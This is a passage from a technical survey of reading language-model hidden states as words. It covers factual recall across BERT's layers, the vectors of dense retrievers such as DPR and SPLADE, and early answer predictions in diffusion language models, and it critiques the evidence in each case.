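The wording of the question can also cause a miss. *E-BERT* (Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze, 2019) lists BERT's score for each LAMA relation, and the 12-layer model got 0.0% on 966 questions about nationality. One of them is "Harumi Inoue is a [MASK] citizen", for which LAMA expects "Japan". The natural word is "Japanese", so the zero probably reflects good grammar rather than missing facts. If an earlier layer were less sensitive to grammar, it could put "Japan" first, and the any-layer method would then count it as forgotten by the last layer.

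To establish real forgetting, researchers would have to show that the answer can no longer be recovered from the last state. They could train separate classifiers on layers 10 and 12 to choose between the correct answer and a plausible wrong one, then test both on new facts. A drop in accuracy at layer 12 would be much better evidence of forgetting than a change in the top-ranked word.

### What fine-tuning changes

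Wallat and colleagues also examined versions of BERT that had received further training, known as fine-tuning, on other tasks. One learned to rank passages from MS MARCO, a collection of search queries and web passages. Two learned to find answers inside a given passage, using two versions of SQuAD. For comparison, two more models continued filling blanks on the same collections. These are the T-REx results:

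| Model | Correct at the last layer | Correct at any layer | Relation types read best before the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT without fine-tuning | 29% | 34% | 7% |
| Ranking (MS MARCO) | 23% | 29% | 2% |
| Blank-filling (SQuAD) | 15% | 23% | 12% |
| Blank-filling (MS MARCO) | 14% | 21% | 10% |
| Question answering (SQuAD 2) | 10% | 19% | 17% |
| Question answering (SQuAD 1) | 6% | 15% | 43% |

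All the models scored about the same up to layer 6, but their scores diverged after that. The ranking model kept the most factual knowledge. Wallat and colleagues suggest this is because ranking passages requires knowing how things are related, whereas a question-answering model can find the answer in the passage it is given.

They also trained a model for entity recognition, which means marking the names of people, places and organisations in a text. For 26% of relation types, an intermediate layer of this model did better than its last layer. But the model had become bad at filling blanks of any kind. Even with a newly trained head, it typically gave the correct word in ordinary Wikipedia text a probability of about 2%, compared with 12% for BERT. We therefore can't tell from its results whether it lost facts or the ability to fill blanks. The ranking model filled ordinary blanks about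 as well as BERT, so its smaller drop on T-REx is more likely to be a loss of facts in particular.

In the extended version, the researchers compared the models fact by fact. They called a fact forgotten if BERT answered it at some layer and the fine-tuned model answered it at none, and learned in the reverse case. On average across the four parts of LAMA, the ranking model forgot 35% of BERT's facts, and the question-answering models forgot 53% and 55%. The same models supposedly learned between 16% and 19%.

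The figures for learning cast doubt on the method. The model trained on SQuAD 1 appeared to gain 28% on Google-RE. Since BERT answered 15% of Google-RE at some layer, that gain is about 4% of all Google-RE facts. But when the researchers searched the SQuAD passages for each fact's subject and answer, they found both in the same document for only 0.51% of Google-RE. Their search may have missed some name variants, but most of the gain can't plausibly come from the training text.

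A more likely explanation is that fine-tuning changes which guesses rank first. Some wrong guesses become right, and some right ones become wrong and count as forgotten. The drop in the last-layer scores, from 29% to 6% on 34,000 questions, is too large to be noise of this kind. But the fact-by-fact percentages need a baseline, such as the same comparison between two copies of BERT trained from different random starting points.

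### Answers that a name gives away

The French actor Jean Marais spoke French, and BERT answers correctly. For Daniel Ceccaldi, a French actor with an Italian-sounding name, it answers "Italian". Poerner and colleagues use such cases to argue that part of BERT's LAMA score comes from guessing by name. They removed the easy questions with two filters:

- The string filter deletes a question if the answer is part of the subject's name, as in "Apple Watch is produced by Apple". It removed 12% of all questions and 81% of those about manufacturers.
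- The name filter asks BERT to complete "Jean is a common name in the following language: [MASK]." It does the same for "Marais", and deletes the original question if the correct answer is in the top three for either name.

The remaining questions form LAMA-UHN, short for "unhelpful names". On Google-RE and T-REx combined, the 12-layer BERT's score fell from 29.2% to 22.3% with the string filter alone, and to 20.2% with both filters.

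The fall is much steeper for some relations. BERT's score on native languages fell from 72.2% to 45.8% after filtering, which implies that it was right on about 92% of the deleted questions. For birthplaces in Google-RE, the score fell from 14.9% to 5.9%, which implies about 60% on the deleted questions.

BERT's score fell mainly because filtering removed the questions with helpful names, not because the remaining questions concern more obscure people. Poerner and colleagues tested a version of BERT that replaces each name with a vector learned from Wikipedia's text and links, so it can't use the name's spelling. Its score fell only from 29.1% to 28.2%, a smaller drop than BERT's, so the filtered questions aren't much harder in general.

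The filters can also delete questions about facts that BERT has stored. BERT's training text may have said many times that Jean Marais spoke French, and the filters would still remove the question. LAMA-UHN is therefore a cleaner set of questions, but its score doesn't estimate how many facts BERT has stored.

*BERT-kNN* (2020) judges BERT's knowledge to be mainly guesswork. The paper added a search component to BERT, which raised its score by about ten points on LAMA and by more on LAMA-UHN. BERT was trained on Wikipedia but still couldn't give many of the answers that the search found there. This shows that BERT failed to store or retrieve those facts, but not that it guessed the answers it got right. Its 74.5% on one-to-one relations is hard to explain by guessing.

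BERTnesia used the original LAMA questions for its layer-by-layer results, so the correct answers it found in intermediate layers include some that can be guessed from a name in the question. Haviv and colleagues did use LAMA-UHN when they extended their idiom study to facts, but only with GPT-2 medium. The model correctly completed 786 of 17,855 statements, or 4.4%. These completions showed the same two phases as the idioms, with the probability of the answer rising quickly from about layer 16.

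In the last two layers, however, the average probability dropped from 0.62 to 0.21. The researchers think this is because most of the statements had several good endings. They checked 100 by hand, and 82 had more than one correct continuation among the model's top five. By the researchers' own criteria, these statements are weak evidence of memory.

### Later tests of recall and guessing

Guessing and recall may also take place in different parts of the network. In *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) examined 1,209 facts that earlier research on GPT-2 XL had treated as recalled. They judged that 510 of the answers probably relied on surface cues, and that 365 of the facts were too obscure for the model to have memorised.

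They then built separate test sets for GPT-2 XL and two Llama 2 models. They isolated guesses based on names by using invented people, about whom no model can have memorised anything. They found the parts of the network that mattered by disrupting the input and restoring individual internal states until the original prediction came back. Feed-forward networks in the middle layers mattered most for recalled facts, while those in late layers at the last position were critical for guesses and name-based answers. If this also holds for BERT, an average curve over all LAMA questions mixes processes that finish at different depths.

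Guessing is still a problem in current tests. In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) trained small English models further on Persian text from which they had removed selected facts. The models had to choose the correct answer from five candidates. They appeared to carry over many more facts from English when the four wrong answers were random answers to the same kind of question than when they were close alternatives, such as other cities in the same country. A model that links a Persian name with Iran can rule out Paris without knowing where the person was born.

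Two studies from 2025 support the broader idea that hidden states can contain facts that the output doesn't show, though both used left-to-right models. In *Layerwise Recall and the Geometry of Interwoven Knowledge in LLMs*, linear probes estimated numerical facts well from the intermediate layers, but the model's eventual output token entered the top 50 of the readout mostly in later layers.

The more careful comparison is by Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*. They measure knowledge in the same way inside and outside the model. For each question, they pair every correct answer with every wrong one and compute

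K = correctly ranked pairs / all pairs

Suppose a question has one correct answer and four wrong ones. If the output probabilities rank the correct answer above two of the wrong ones, K is 0.5. If a classifier reading the hidden states ranks it above three, K is 0.75, a relative gap of 50%. The team used about 1,700 questions on relations that are hard to guess, such as a person's spouse or a book's author, and trained the classifier on other questions.

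Across three models, the classifier's K was on average 40% higher than that of the best method based on output probabilities. The gap ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. For 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the correct answer above every wrong one, although the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

This design avoids the main weakness of BERTnesia, because a single scoring method ranks all the answers and can't add up chance successes from different layers. It is also an easier test, since the classifier only has to recognise a supplied answer, whereas BERT has to produce one from its whole vocabulary. No one seems to have repeated BERTnesia's layer-by-layer counts with controls of this kind, so it remains uncertain how many facts can be read from BERT's intermediate layers but not from its last layer.

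## What do vectors made for document search say when read as words?

Many search systems use a retrained BERT to turn a whole question or document into a single vector. The retraining doesn't involve predicting words from that vector. In 2022, Ram and colleagues passed such vectors through BERT's original prediction head, and many of the top-ranked words still fit the text.

### How dense retrieval works

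A dense retriever has two encoders. One turns a question q into a vector e_q, and the other turns a passage p into a vector e_p. The system usually scores a pair by the dot product of the two vectors:

s(q, p) = e_q · e_p

The search system computes the passage vectors in advance, so for each new question it only has to encode the question and find the passages with the highest scores.

Ram and colleagues mainly examined DPR (Dense Passage Retriever), whose two encoders both start as copies of the 12-layer BERT. DPR's vector for a whole text is the last hidden state at [CLS], a special symbol that BERT places at the start of every input. Other retrievers average the states at all positions.

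Training uses questions paired with passages that answer them. The passages that belong to other questions in the same batch serve as wrong answers, and training minimises

loss = −log [exp s(q, p⁺) / Σ exp s(q, p)]

Here p⁺ is the right passage, and the sum runs over all passages in the batch. If the right passage scores 2 and the only wrong one scores 0, the loss is 0.13. Raising the right passage's score to 4 lowers the loss to 0.02.

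There was little reason to expect readable words from these vectors. Training for document search changes the encoders but not the prediction head. The head had also learned to decode the state at a single blank, whereas a passage vector represents about a hundred words.

The loss doesn't tie the vectors to the head's directions either. Rotating every question and passage vector identically leaves all the dot products unchanged, so the rotated retriever would find the same passages, but its readouts would be gibberish, as in nostalgebraist's thought experiment. DPR's readouts probably stay legible because training starts from BERT and changes it only moderately.

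### Words shared by the question and the passage

The researchers took questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries with answers in Wikipedia, and listed the tokens that each question shares with its correct passage, leaving out punctuation and stop words such as "the". After retrieval training, 63% of the shared tokens were in the top 20 of the question's readout, and 53% were in the top 20 of the passage's. Before retrieval training, the figures for BERT were 16% and 8%.

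The figure for questions is less remarkable because questions are short. "Where do the great lakes meet the ocean" has only a few content words, which can all fit in a list of 20. A 100-word passage has more content words than the list can hold, so it matters which ones come first.

Ram and colleagues measured this with the reciprocal rank, which is 1 for first place, 0.5 for second and 0.1 for tenth. In the passage readouts, the average (times 100) was 26.1 for shared tokens and 3.0 for passage tokens overall. An average near 26 can occur even when most shared tokens rank far below fourth. For example, four tokens at ranks 1, 50, 500 and 5,000 would average about 25.6.

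The researchers describe the passage encoder as implicitly predicting which of the passage's words people will use in their questions. A simpler description is that the readout ranks words about the passage's topic highly, and people ask about that topic. Even before retrieval training, BERT's readout ranked tokens shared by the question and passage above passage tokens in general (1.4 against 0.5). A fairer comparison would match each shared token with one that is equally rare overall and equally frequent in the passage, but absent from the question.

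A method that doesn't use the head also shows that shared words matter. *Interpretability Analysis of Domain Adapted Dense Retrievers* (2025) used Integrated Gradients, which divides a similarity score among the input tokens, and found that dense retrievers match both identical and related terms. For one query, "volatile" raised documents' scores even though the query didn't contain the word.

Two of Ram and colleagues' examples show how much the readouts vary in quality. These are the first seven of the top 20 tokens:

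| Text | Readout |
|---|---|
| Question: "where do the great lakes meet the ocean" | lakes, lake, shore, ocean, confluence, river, water |
| Passage on the Great Lakes | lakes, lake, the, canada, great, freshwater, water |
| Question: "who sings does he love me with reba" | duet, song, love, music, solo, re, he |
| Passage on the song "Does He Love You" | he, you, him, i, it, she, his |

"Re" is the first piece of "reba". The last readout consists of pronouns, and nobody could tell from it that the passage describes a country duet. Some of the apparent matches could be luck, so the counts over the whole collection are better evidence than the examples.

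### Does "nine" show that the model knows the answer?

For the question "How many judges currently serve on the Supreme court?", DPR's readout includes "justices" and the correct answer, "nine", neither of which is in the question. Ram and colleagues call such words query expansion if they also appear in the correct passage. Search engines have long added related words to queries by other means, because a relevant document may use different words from the question. Almost 14% of the top five tokens in DPR's question readouts are expansions.

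The researchers suggest that answer words may mean the model has already learned the answer, either from BERT's original training or from similar questions in DPR's training. A more modest explanation is that passages about the Supreme Court often mention nine justices, and training makes question vectors resemble the vectors of those passages. "Nine" could then appear for any question about the court, including one about who appointed the judges.

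Another example shows how weak a match can be. For the question of which independent record label southern soul was the sound of, DPR's readout includes "motown", the answer listed in the data set, along with "nashville", "blues", "gospel" and "jazz". The accompanying passage describes the Detroit or Motown style and southern soul as two separate styles, so "motown" may be there only because it's a famous name in soul music. For the questions about the Great Lakes and the duet, the full names of the answers, the Saint Lawrence River and Linda Davis, are missing from the top 20.

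Changing the question would be a better test. The UK Supreme Court has twelve judges, so a model that stores the fact should rank "twelve" above "nine" when the question names that court.

### Token amnesia

DPR can't find the right passage for "Where was Michael Jack born?", although the passage contains the sentence "Michael Jack was born in Folkestone, England". In the passage's readout, "michael" ranks low even though it's in the title. Ram and colleagues call this token amnesia.

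To see whether it correlates with failed searches, they used BM25, a standard keyword method that scores documents by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. They kept only the questions for which BM25 ranked a correct passage in the top five. These passages must share important words with the question, so a retriever that picked up exact words should find them too.

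For each pair, the researchers recorded the rank of the lowest-ranked shared token. When DPR also had the passage in its top five, this token typically ranked much higher in the passage's readout than when DPR failed. The questions' readouts showed the same trend.

Low ranks and failed searches are only correlated, and obscure names could explain both. If few people called Jack appeared in DPR's training data, DPR might encode the passage badly in many ways, and the low rank for "michael" would be just one of them. DPR's search doesn't use the readout, so a low rank can't itself cause a failure. For the search to fail, the vector would have to lack something that the dot product depends on.

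### Adding the missing words back

The researchers tried to repair the vectors without retraining the model. For each token t in the vocabulary, they searched for a vector sₜ that the head reads as that token:

sₜ = the vector s that maximises log head(s)[t]

They used the head to find s, adjusting s step by step until the head gave t a probability of about 0.9. The token's ordinary embedding might not have worked, because BERT's head transforms its input before comparing it with the embeddings. They then whitened the vectors, which removes correlations between coordinates and gives all coordinates the same spread.

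To enrich a text of n tokens, they average the vectors of its tokens, weighted by rarity, and add the result to the original vector:

l = (1/n) Σ wₜ·sₜ, scaled to length 1

e′ = e + λ·l

The weight wₜ is the inverse document frequency, essentially the logarithm of the number of passages divided by the number that contain the token. A token found in one passage out of ten gets a weight of about 2.3, and a token found in one out of 10,000 gets 9.2. The constant λ, which was 5 for DPR, controls how strongly the words count.

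Ram and colleagues tested this on DPR and two other retrievers: S-MPNet, a stronger model trained on many data sets, and Spider, a model trained without labelled questions. EntityQuestions consists of simple questions about people, places and things. The EntityQuestions and SQuAD scores are the percentage of questions with a correct passage in the top 20. The BEIR score is a ranking score averaged over 18 search tasks.

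| Retriever | EntityQuestions | SQuAD | BEIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPR | 49.7 → 65.4 | 48.9 → 59.7 | 21.4 → 26.4 |
| S-MPNet | 57.6 → 68.5 | 65.5 → 69.0 | 43.1 → 44.1 |
| Spider | 66.3 → 68.9 | 61.0 → 62.8 | 27.4 → 29.5 |
| BM25 | 71.4 | 71.2 | 42.9 |

Every average improved, but BM25 still beat all the enriched models on EntityQuestions and SQuAD. More than half of S-MPNet's gain on BEIR comes from one task, ArguAna, which involves finding counterarguments to a given argument. Its score there rose from 39.6 to 49.2, but its average gain on the other 17 tasks was only about half a point. However, DPR lost 1.5 points on Natural Questions, the data it was trained on, and Spider lost 3.8 on SciFact, a set of scientific claims.

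### What the repair proves

Multiplying out the new score shows where the gains could come from:

e′_q · e′_p = e_q·e_p + λ(e_q·l_p + l_q·e_p) + λ²·l_q·l_p

The term e_q·l_p is consistent with the amnesia explanation. If the question's vector already contains "michael" and the passage's doesn't, adding it to the passage's vector lets the two match on that word.

The last term, l_q·l_p, compares the question's added words with the passage's added words and ignores the original vectors. If the vectors of different tokens were at right angles, this term would be positive only when the two texts share tokens, and rare tokens would count most, which is close to what BM25 computes. The term is multiplied by λ², which is 25 for DPR. The repair could therefore succeed because it adds a keyword search to the dense one, even if DPR's original vectors had lost no information.

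Enriching only the passages would separate the two explanations, because the last term would disappear. Ram and colleagues varied other parts of the method instead. These are DPR's top-20 results on the development set of EntityQuestions:

| Version | Correct passage in the top 20 |
|---|---|
| Original DPR | 50.4% |
| Full enrichment | 65.2% |
| All tokens weighted equally | 57.7% |
| BERT's ordinary embeddings instead of sₜ | 61.8% |
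| No whitening | 61.4% |
| No scaling to length 1 | 63.0% |

Weighting by rarity accounts for about half of the gain, as one would expect if the method works partly like BM25. More than three quarters of the gain remains with BERT's ordinary embeddings, so most of the improvement doesn't depend on vectors that the head decodes as particular words. The repair shows that DPR makes too little use of exact words and that adding them helps, but not that a word ranked low in the readout was missing from the vector.

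### SPLADE: the readout as a search index

Formal, Piwowarski and Clinchant (2021), in *SPLADE*, trained the head's output to do the searching. Their model runs a text through BERT, applies the head at every position, and combines the logits into one weight for each token j in the vocabulary:

wⱼ = Σᵢ log(1 + ReLU(zᵢⱼ))

Here zᵢⱼ is the logit of token j at position i, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The logarithm keeps single words from dominating, since a logit of 3 gives a weight of 1.39 and a logit of 6 only 1.95. A document's score is the dot product of its weights and the query's weights. If most weights are zero, an ordinary keyword index can store them.

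A penalty in the training loss pushes weights towards zero. It averages each token's weight over the documents in a batch, squares each average, and sums the results. In a batch of four documents, one token with a weight of 1 in all of them adds 1 to the penalty. Four tokens that each have a weight of 1 in a different document add only 0.25 in total. The penalty therefore discourages giving weight to the same token in many documents.

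For a passage about bow legs, SPLADE gave "than", "you" and "be" a weight of zero and added words such as "leg" (1.62), "exercise" (0.64), "bones" (0.63) and "treatment" (0.35). It also added "arrow" (0.7), which relates to a different meaning of "bow". On MS MARCO, the collection of web queries, SPLADE scored 0.322, compared with 0.184 for BM25 and 0.335 for the best dense retriever compared. The score is the reciprocal rank of the first relevant passage, averaged over queries, with zero for a query if no relevant passage is in the top ten.

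SPLADE computes its search results from the weights it gives to words, but those words need not have their usual meanings. If the model swapped its weights for "pedro" and "spoon" in every query and document, all the results would stay the same. Training only requires queries and relevant documents to share a token.

Polyakov, Scells and Eickhoff (2026) studied the odd tokens that result in *Understanding Wacky Weights*. They score an added token as "wacky" if it has little importance in the documents that the query retrieves. The top-ranked tokens for one SPLADE version include first names such as "edmund", "janet" and "mira". They also noticed that names such as "Pedro" seemed to stand for topics related to Latin America.

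Polyakov and colleagues tested whether these tokens matter by deleting the wackiest ones from queries and comparing the results with deleting the same number of added tokens at random. For SPLADE-v3 on MS MARCO, deleting many wacky tokens did clearly more harm than random deletion. For SPLADE-v2, there was no clear difference. On nine of ten other collections, wacky tokens mattered no more than random ones, and they suspect that the models use wacky tokens to fit the data they were trained on. So even an odd token like "edmund" can sometimes improve the search.

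### Do newer text embeddings give readable words?

Many newer retrievers start from large left-to-right models instead of BERT. In *A Text is Worth Several Tokens*, Nie, Zhang and Wu (2024) read the vectors of eight such retrievers as words, using the output table of the model each one was built from. For a sentence about a video game released in November 2003, the original models mostly gave words like "and" and "the". The versions adapted for embedding gave words like "game" and "November", and in some cases "Nintendo", which the sentence doesn't mention.

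Much of the change comes from one direction that is prominent in the original models' vectors and mainly raises the scores of uninformative words. When Nie and colleagues subtracted a fixed amount of this direction u from an original model's vector h, words from the text came to the top. These models multiply the vector by the output table E without BERT's extra steps, so the effect is easy to write down:

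E·(h − a·u) = E·h − a·E·u

The last term is the same for every text, so subtracting it lowers each token's score by a fixed amount and adds no information about the text. The content words were therefore already in the readout, ranked below the common ones. A similar effect may have lowered the 16% and 8% figures for BERT before retrieval training. Subtracting BERT's average readout before counting would show how much of DPR's improvement is new.

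Studies from 2025 and 2026 mostly agree with this. *Let LLMs Speak Embedding Languages* (2025) describes a model that generates a series of tokens as part of its embedding. Before contrastive training, these tokens were often generic. After training, the model produced "why", "hard" and "card" in the early steps when given "Why is it so hard to track down this card?"

Wu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Your UnEmbedding Matrix is Secretly a Feature Lens for Text Embeddings*, found that common words ranked highest in the readouts of three language models that had not been trained to produce embeddings. Mistral's readout for a paragraph about the logit lens began with a comma, "the" and "in". They used singular value decomposition to split the output table into directions, then removed the directions with the largest and smallest singular values, which contributed most to frequent words. After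 this change, the readout began with "hidden" and "activation".

The filter also improved the average score on MTEB, a large collection of embedding tests, by 2.4% to 14.1% in the main experiments. Removing the middle directions instead gave the worst results of any variant tested. A large component shared by all texts makes their vectors more similar. For example, if two unrelated texts have content vectors of length 1 at right angles, adding the same component of length 3, perpendicular to both, raises their cosine similarity from 0 to 0.9. The filter may therefore help by removing this shared component, whether or not it reads as "the".

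In *Text2Token*, An, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a model specifically to produce text vectors that predict key words. Trained without labels, it outperformed the version of LLM2Vec, a leading embedding method, that also trains without them. Training for readable words can therefore produce good embeddings. Their examples also include misleading word pieces like the "To" of "Togo". For a text about the Noori, a stringed instrument, several readouts contain "No", the first piece of its name.

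The top words can also exaggerate differences between vectors. Nie and colleagues gave LLM2Vec one sentence by someone who enjoyed a film and another by someone who didn't. The top words for both were ones like "movie" and "cinema". When they added an instruction to classify emotions, the top words became "joy" and "happiness" for the first sentence and "sad" and "disappointment" for the second. The two lists no longer shared any words, but the cosine similarity of the vectors fell only from 0.821 to 0.814.

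*LLM2Vec-Gen* (2026) argues that contrastive training discards a language model's output semantics, and it trains embeddings to represent the response the model would have given, rather than the input. That argument doesn't have to conflict with the readable key words, which mostly describe the input.

The pattern doesn't hold for all BERT-style retrievers. In preliminary experiments, Nie and colleagues didn't find it in many models with fewer than a billion parameters, including SimCSE, GTE, Contriever and E5. They suspect that training changes small models more, and that BERT's more complicated head weakens the link between a text vector and the token embeddings. DPR's vectors can be read as words, but another retriever's may not be, so anyone who wants to read them this way has to check first.

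A retriever can have word-like structure even when its vectors can't be read as words. In *Latent Terms*, Clavié, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied a version of Contriever and two other retrievers. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites each token's hidden state as a combination of a few features from a large learned set, in this case 16 out of 32,768. They then ran BM25 on the features as if they were words.

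For Contriever and the other single-vector model, this search worked better than comparing the models' own vectors and needed no training on search data. Clavié and colleagues applied the method to individual tokens' states, so their results don't show that the single vector for a whole text contains the same features. The features also have no names, so a researcher has to work out what each one means from the texts that activate it.

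## Can the readout foretell text that a diffusion model has not yet written?

BERT fills a blank in a single pass, while a masked diffusion language model writes a whole text by filling blanks over many passes. In each pass, the diffusion model predicts a token for every remaining blank, so researchers can compare its predictions with the words it later writes.

### Writing by filling blanks

Training works much as it does for BERT, except that the share of masked tokens varies from almost none to all of them. To answer a question, the model receives the question followed by a fixed number of [MASK] symbols, for example 128. It then repeats a denoising step, which He, Welleck and Fried (2026), in *Reasoning with Latent Tokens in Diffusion Language Models*, describe roughly as follows:

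1. The model processes the whole sequence and computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary at every masked position.
2. A rule called the sampler picks one or more of these positions.
3. The sampler writes a token at each chosen position, either the likeliest one or a random draw from the probabilities. It discards the predictions for all the other positions.

In the standard version, a token stays fixed once it is written. *Lookahead Unmasking Elicits Accurate Decoding in Diffusion Language Models* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) lists three common ways to choose which blanks to fill next: by the probability of the top token, by its lead over the runner-up, or by the entropy of the whole distribution. These can lead to different choices. If the top two tokens have probabilities of 0.60 and 0.35 at one blank, and 0.50 and 0.05 at another, the first rule selects the first blank,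 while the second rule selects the other because its lead is 0.45 instead of 0.25. Many systems also divide the text into blocks of, say, 32 tokens and finish one block before starting the next.

At a masked position, the last layer's readout is the model's own prediction, so the head can certainly decode that state. An earlier layer's readout is a raw projection and has all the problems it had in BERT. A model with 32 layers that takes 64 steps has 2,048 readouts for each position.

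The states at the other blanks affect the blank being filled, even though the sampler discards their predictions. He and colleagues trained a version of the model in which masked positions could not attend to one another. Its accuracy was 68.1% on Sudoku, compared with 80.2% for the ordinary model, and 71.5% on Zebra logic puzzles, compared with 96.9%. The lower accuracy doesn't show that the useful part of those states is the part the head turns into words.

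### Predictions blur with distance

In *On the Role of Discreteness in Diffusion LLMs*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested how far ahead the last layer's predictions reach. They gave LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter diffusion model, a question about whether brain cells can move, followed by 128 blanks. They ran the model once and recorded the top three tokens at each blank.

At the first three blanks, the predictions were confident and fitted the question, with words such as "Yes" and "brain". Between roughly the 13th and 30th blanks, they were common tokens such as "the" and punctuation marks. After that, the model gave a high probability to the token that marks the end of a text. The researchers saw the same pattern with 100 other prompts.

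Their explanation is that a blank far from any visible word has little context, so the best prediction gives each token a probability close to its overall frequency.

A list of common words doesn't prove that the model can't yet predict what it will write, though. The model may predict a word without predicting its position. Suppose the answer is certain to contain "migrate" exactly once, and each of 20 blanks is equally likely to hold it. "Migrate" then has a probability of 5% at each blank. If "the" has 6% at each, it ranks first at all 20, and someone who reads only the top token at each blank would never see "migrate".

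Adding up each word's probability over the 20 blanks would reveal it. "Migrate" would total 1 and "the" 1.2. For an unrelated question, "the" would still total about 1.2, but "migrate" would total close to zero.

### Likely words that form an unlikely phrase

The predictions for neighbouring blanks also don't have to fit together, as with "New Angeles". Suppose a model has to complete "He ordered [MASK] [MASK]", and only four phrases are possible:

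| Phrase | Probability |
|---|---|
| ice cream | 0.35 |
| red wine | 0.25 |
| red meat | 0.20 |
| hot soup | 0.20 |

At the first blank, "red" has a probability of 0.45, "ice" 0.35 and "hot" 0.20. At the second, "cream" is the most likely word at 0.35, followed by "wine" at 0.25. Choosing the most likely word at each blank gives "red cream", which has a probability of zero. Sampling each word independently from its blank's probabilities would produce an impossible pair 63.5% of the time.

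Filling one blank at a time avoids this. If the sampler writes "red" first, the next pass raises the probability of "wine" to 0.56 and of "meat" to 0.44, and "cream" is no longer a candidate. The resulting phrase makes sense, but "red wine" is still less likely than "ice cream".

Jin and colleagues trace the problem to training, which scores the prediction at each blank separately. In the answer about brain cells, LLaDA gave "brain" a noticeable probability at two neighbouring blanks, so filling them together could produce "brain brain". They note that, to avoid such combinations, large diffusion models often either write one token per pass or almost always choose the most likely token.

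This complicates any score that compares a readout with the finished text. If the sampler writes "cream" first, the readout at the other blank changes from "red" to "ice". The score then counts the earlier "red" as a failed prediction, although the model's estimates for the four phrases did not change.

### Is the answer there halfway?

A final answer is easier to track than ordinary text because researchers know roughly where it will appear. *Diffusion Language Models Know the Answer Before Decoding* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested LLaDA on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. For runs that ended with the correct answer, it recorded the first step at which the top tokens in the answer's place matched that answer.

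| Order of filling | Correct within a quarter of the steps | Correct within half of the steps |
|---|---|---|
| Most confident first | 7.9% | 24.2% |
| Most confident first, with "Answer:" supplied | 59.7% | 75.8% |
| Random | 88.5% | 97.2% |

The researchers' headline figure of 97% comes from the random order. Halfway through, the sampler has written half of all the tokens, so a one-token answer has a 50% chance of already being in the text, in which case reading it out is no longer a prediction. The selection of runs that end correctly also matters. A random order often writes the answer before most of the working, so these are probably the runs where LLaDA needed little working. In a separate comparison with shorter outputs, LLaDA solved 63.8% of the problems with the random order and 71.3% with the confident order.

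The 75.8% figure is better evidence of foresight. For this result, the researchers placed the word "Answer:" near the end of the blanks, and the sampler filled in the text one 32-token block at a time. If the answer was in the last of the eight blocks, the sampler did not reach it until seven eighths of the steps were over. Without "Answer:", the share was 24.2%, which suggests that much of LLaDA's early uncertainty was about where the answer would go.

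Counting the first match gives the model many tries, which is also the weakness of BERTnesia's count of facts found at any layer. Li and colleagues report figures of up to 99% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with four options per question. Five independent random guesses among four letters would include the right one 76% of the time.

An early correct answer can also disappear. *Time Is a Feature* (2025) examined the runs that Li and colleagues left out and found that many questions had a correct answer at some intermediate step but a wrong one at the end. One possible cause is a mistake elsewhere in the text, since the sampler can't change a token once it is written. When Lee and colleagues inserted an error into simple subtraction problems, the model's average confidence in its later predictions fell from 0.97 to 0.82.

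A stricter test is to act on the readout without knowing the correct answer. Li and colleagues built a stopping rule called Prophet, which tracks the gap between the top two logits, averaged over the answer's positions. When the gap is large enough, Prophet writes all the remaining tokens at once. For GSM8K, the required gap is 8 in the first third of the run, 5 in the second and 3.5 in the last. A gap of 5 means the top token is about 148 times as likely as the runner-up.

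Prophet stopped after an average of 160 of the 256 steps and got 77.9% of the problems right, compared with 77.1% for full runs. By this measure, the answer becomes dependable a little over 60% of the way through, much later than the first matches. Not all of this saving is due to early answers, since using 128 steps and writing two tokens in each still gave 76.2%. On HumanEval, a test of writing short programs, Prophet cut the number of steps by only about a sixth.

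Stability is a useful sign of correctness in these runs. When LLaDA's final answer was wrong, the last change to it usually came in the final 20% of the steps. *Just on Time* (2026) applies this to single tokens, writing each one as soon as its prediction seems stable. *CAI-DLLM* (2026) counts a token as stable when its top prediction stays the same for three steps. It found that confidence at the first step separates tokens that settle easily from those that don't.

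In one of Li and colleagues' examples, a robe takes two bolts of blue fibre and half as much white. Halfway through the run, the model had filled in the answer "3" while the calculation 2/2 = 1 was still blank. So it did not get the answer by reading its written calculation, though it may have done the same arithmetic in the hidden states at the blanks.

### Reading every layer at every step

In *Steering Without Breaking*, Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah (2026) extended the readout to earlier layers. They generated texts with four diffusion models, read the hidden states from a range of layers at every denoising step, and compared the top token at each position with the token in the finished text. They call this the Diffusion Logit Lens.

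MDLM and SEDD each have 124 million parameters and 12 layers, but they were trained differently. Dream, which was adapted from the left-to-right model Qwen2.5, has 7 billion parameters and 28 layers. LLaDA has 32 layers and was a diffusion model from the start.

For MDLM, the researchers used 200 texts, each written in 128 steps. The table gives the share of positions where the readout agreed with the finished text, with layers and steps counted from zero:

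| Layer | Step 0 | Step 64 | Step 127 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02% | 11.3% | 20.9% |
| 5 | 3.8% | 37.9% | 54.9% |
| 8 | 3.8% | 53.3% | 77.4% |
| 11 (last) | 3.6% | 60.1% | 86.9% |

Most of the last layer's rise in agreement from 3.6% to 86.9% comes from copying rather than better foresight. By the last step, almost every token is visible, and a readout at a visible position only has to repeat its input. At masked positions alone, agreement rose from 3.6% to 53.1%.

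Copying could produce a similar curve by itself. If a readout repeated 87% of the visible tokens and never predicted a blank correctly, its score would be about 43% halfway through and 86% at the last step. The real score at step 64 was 60.1%. If half of the tokens were visible by then and the readout repeated 87% of them, it predicted about a third of the blanks correctly.

The figures for masked positions also have problems. MDLM generated these texts without a prompt, so its input at step 0 was entirely masked. Guessing the same common token at every position could score 3.6%.

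At the last step, the sampler fills the remaining blanks immediately, so the 53.1% doesn't involve looking ahead. If the sampler draws tokens according to their probabilities, a top token with a probability of 0.53 will match the draw 53% of the time. The figure then measures how confident MDLM is, and even a perfect model would score below 100% wherever several words fit. To measure foresight, researchers would have to plot agreement at each blank against the number of steps until the sampler fills it.

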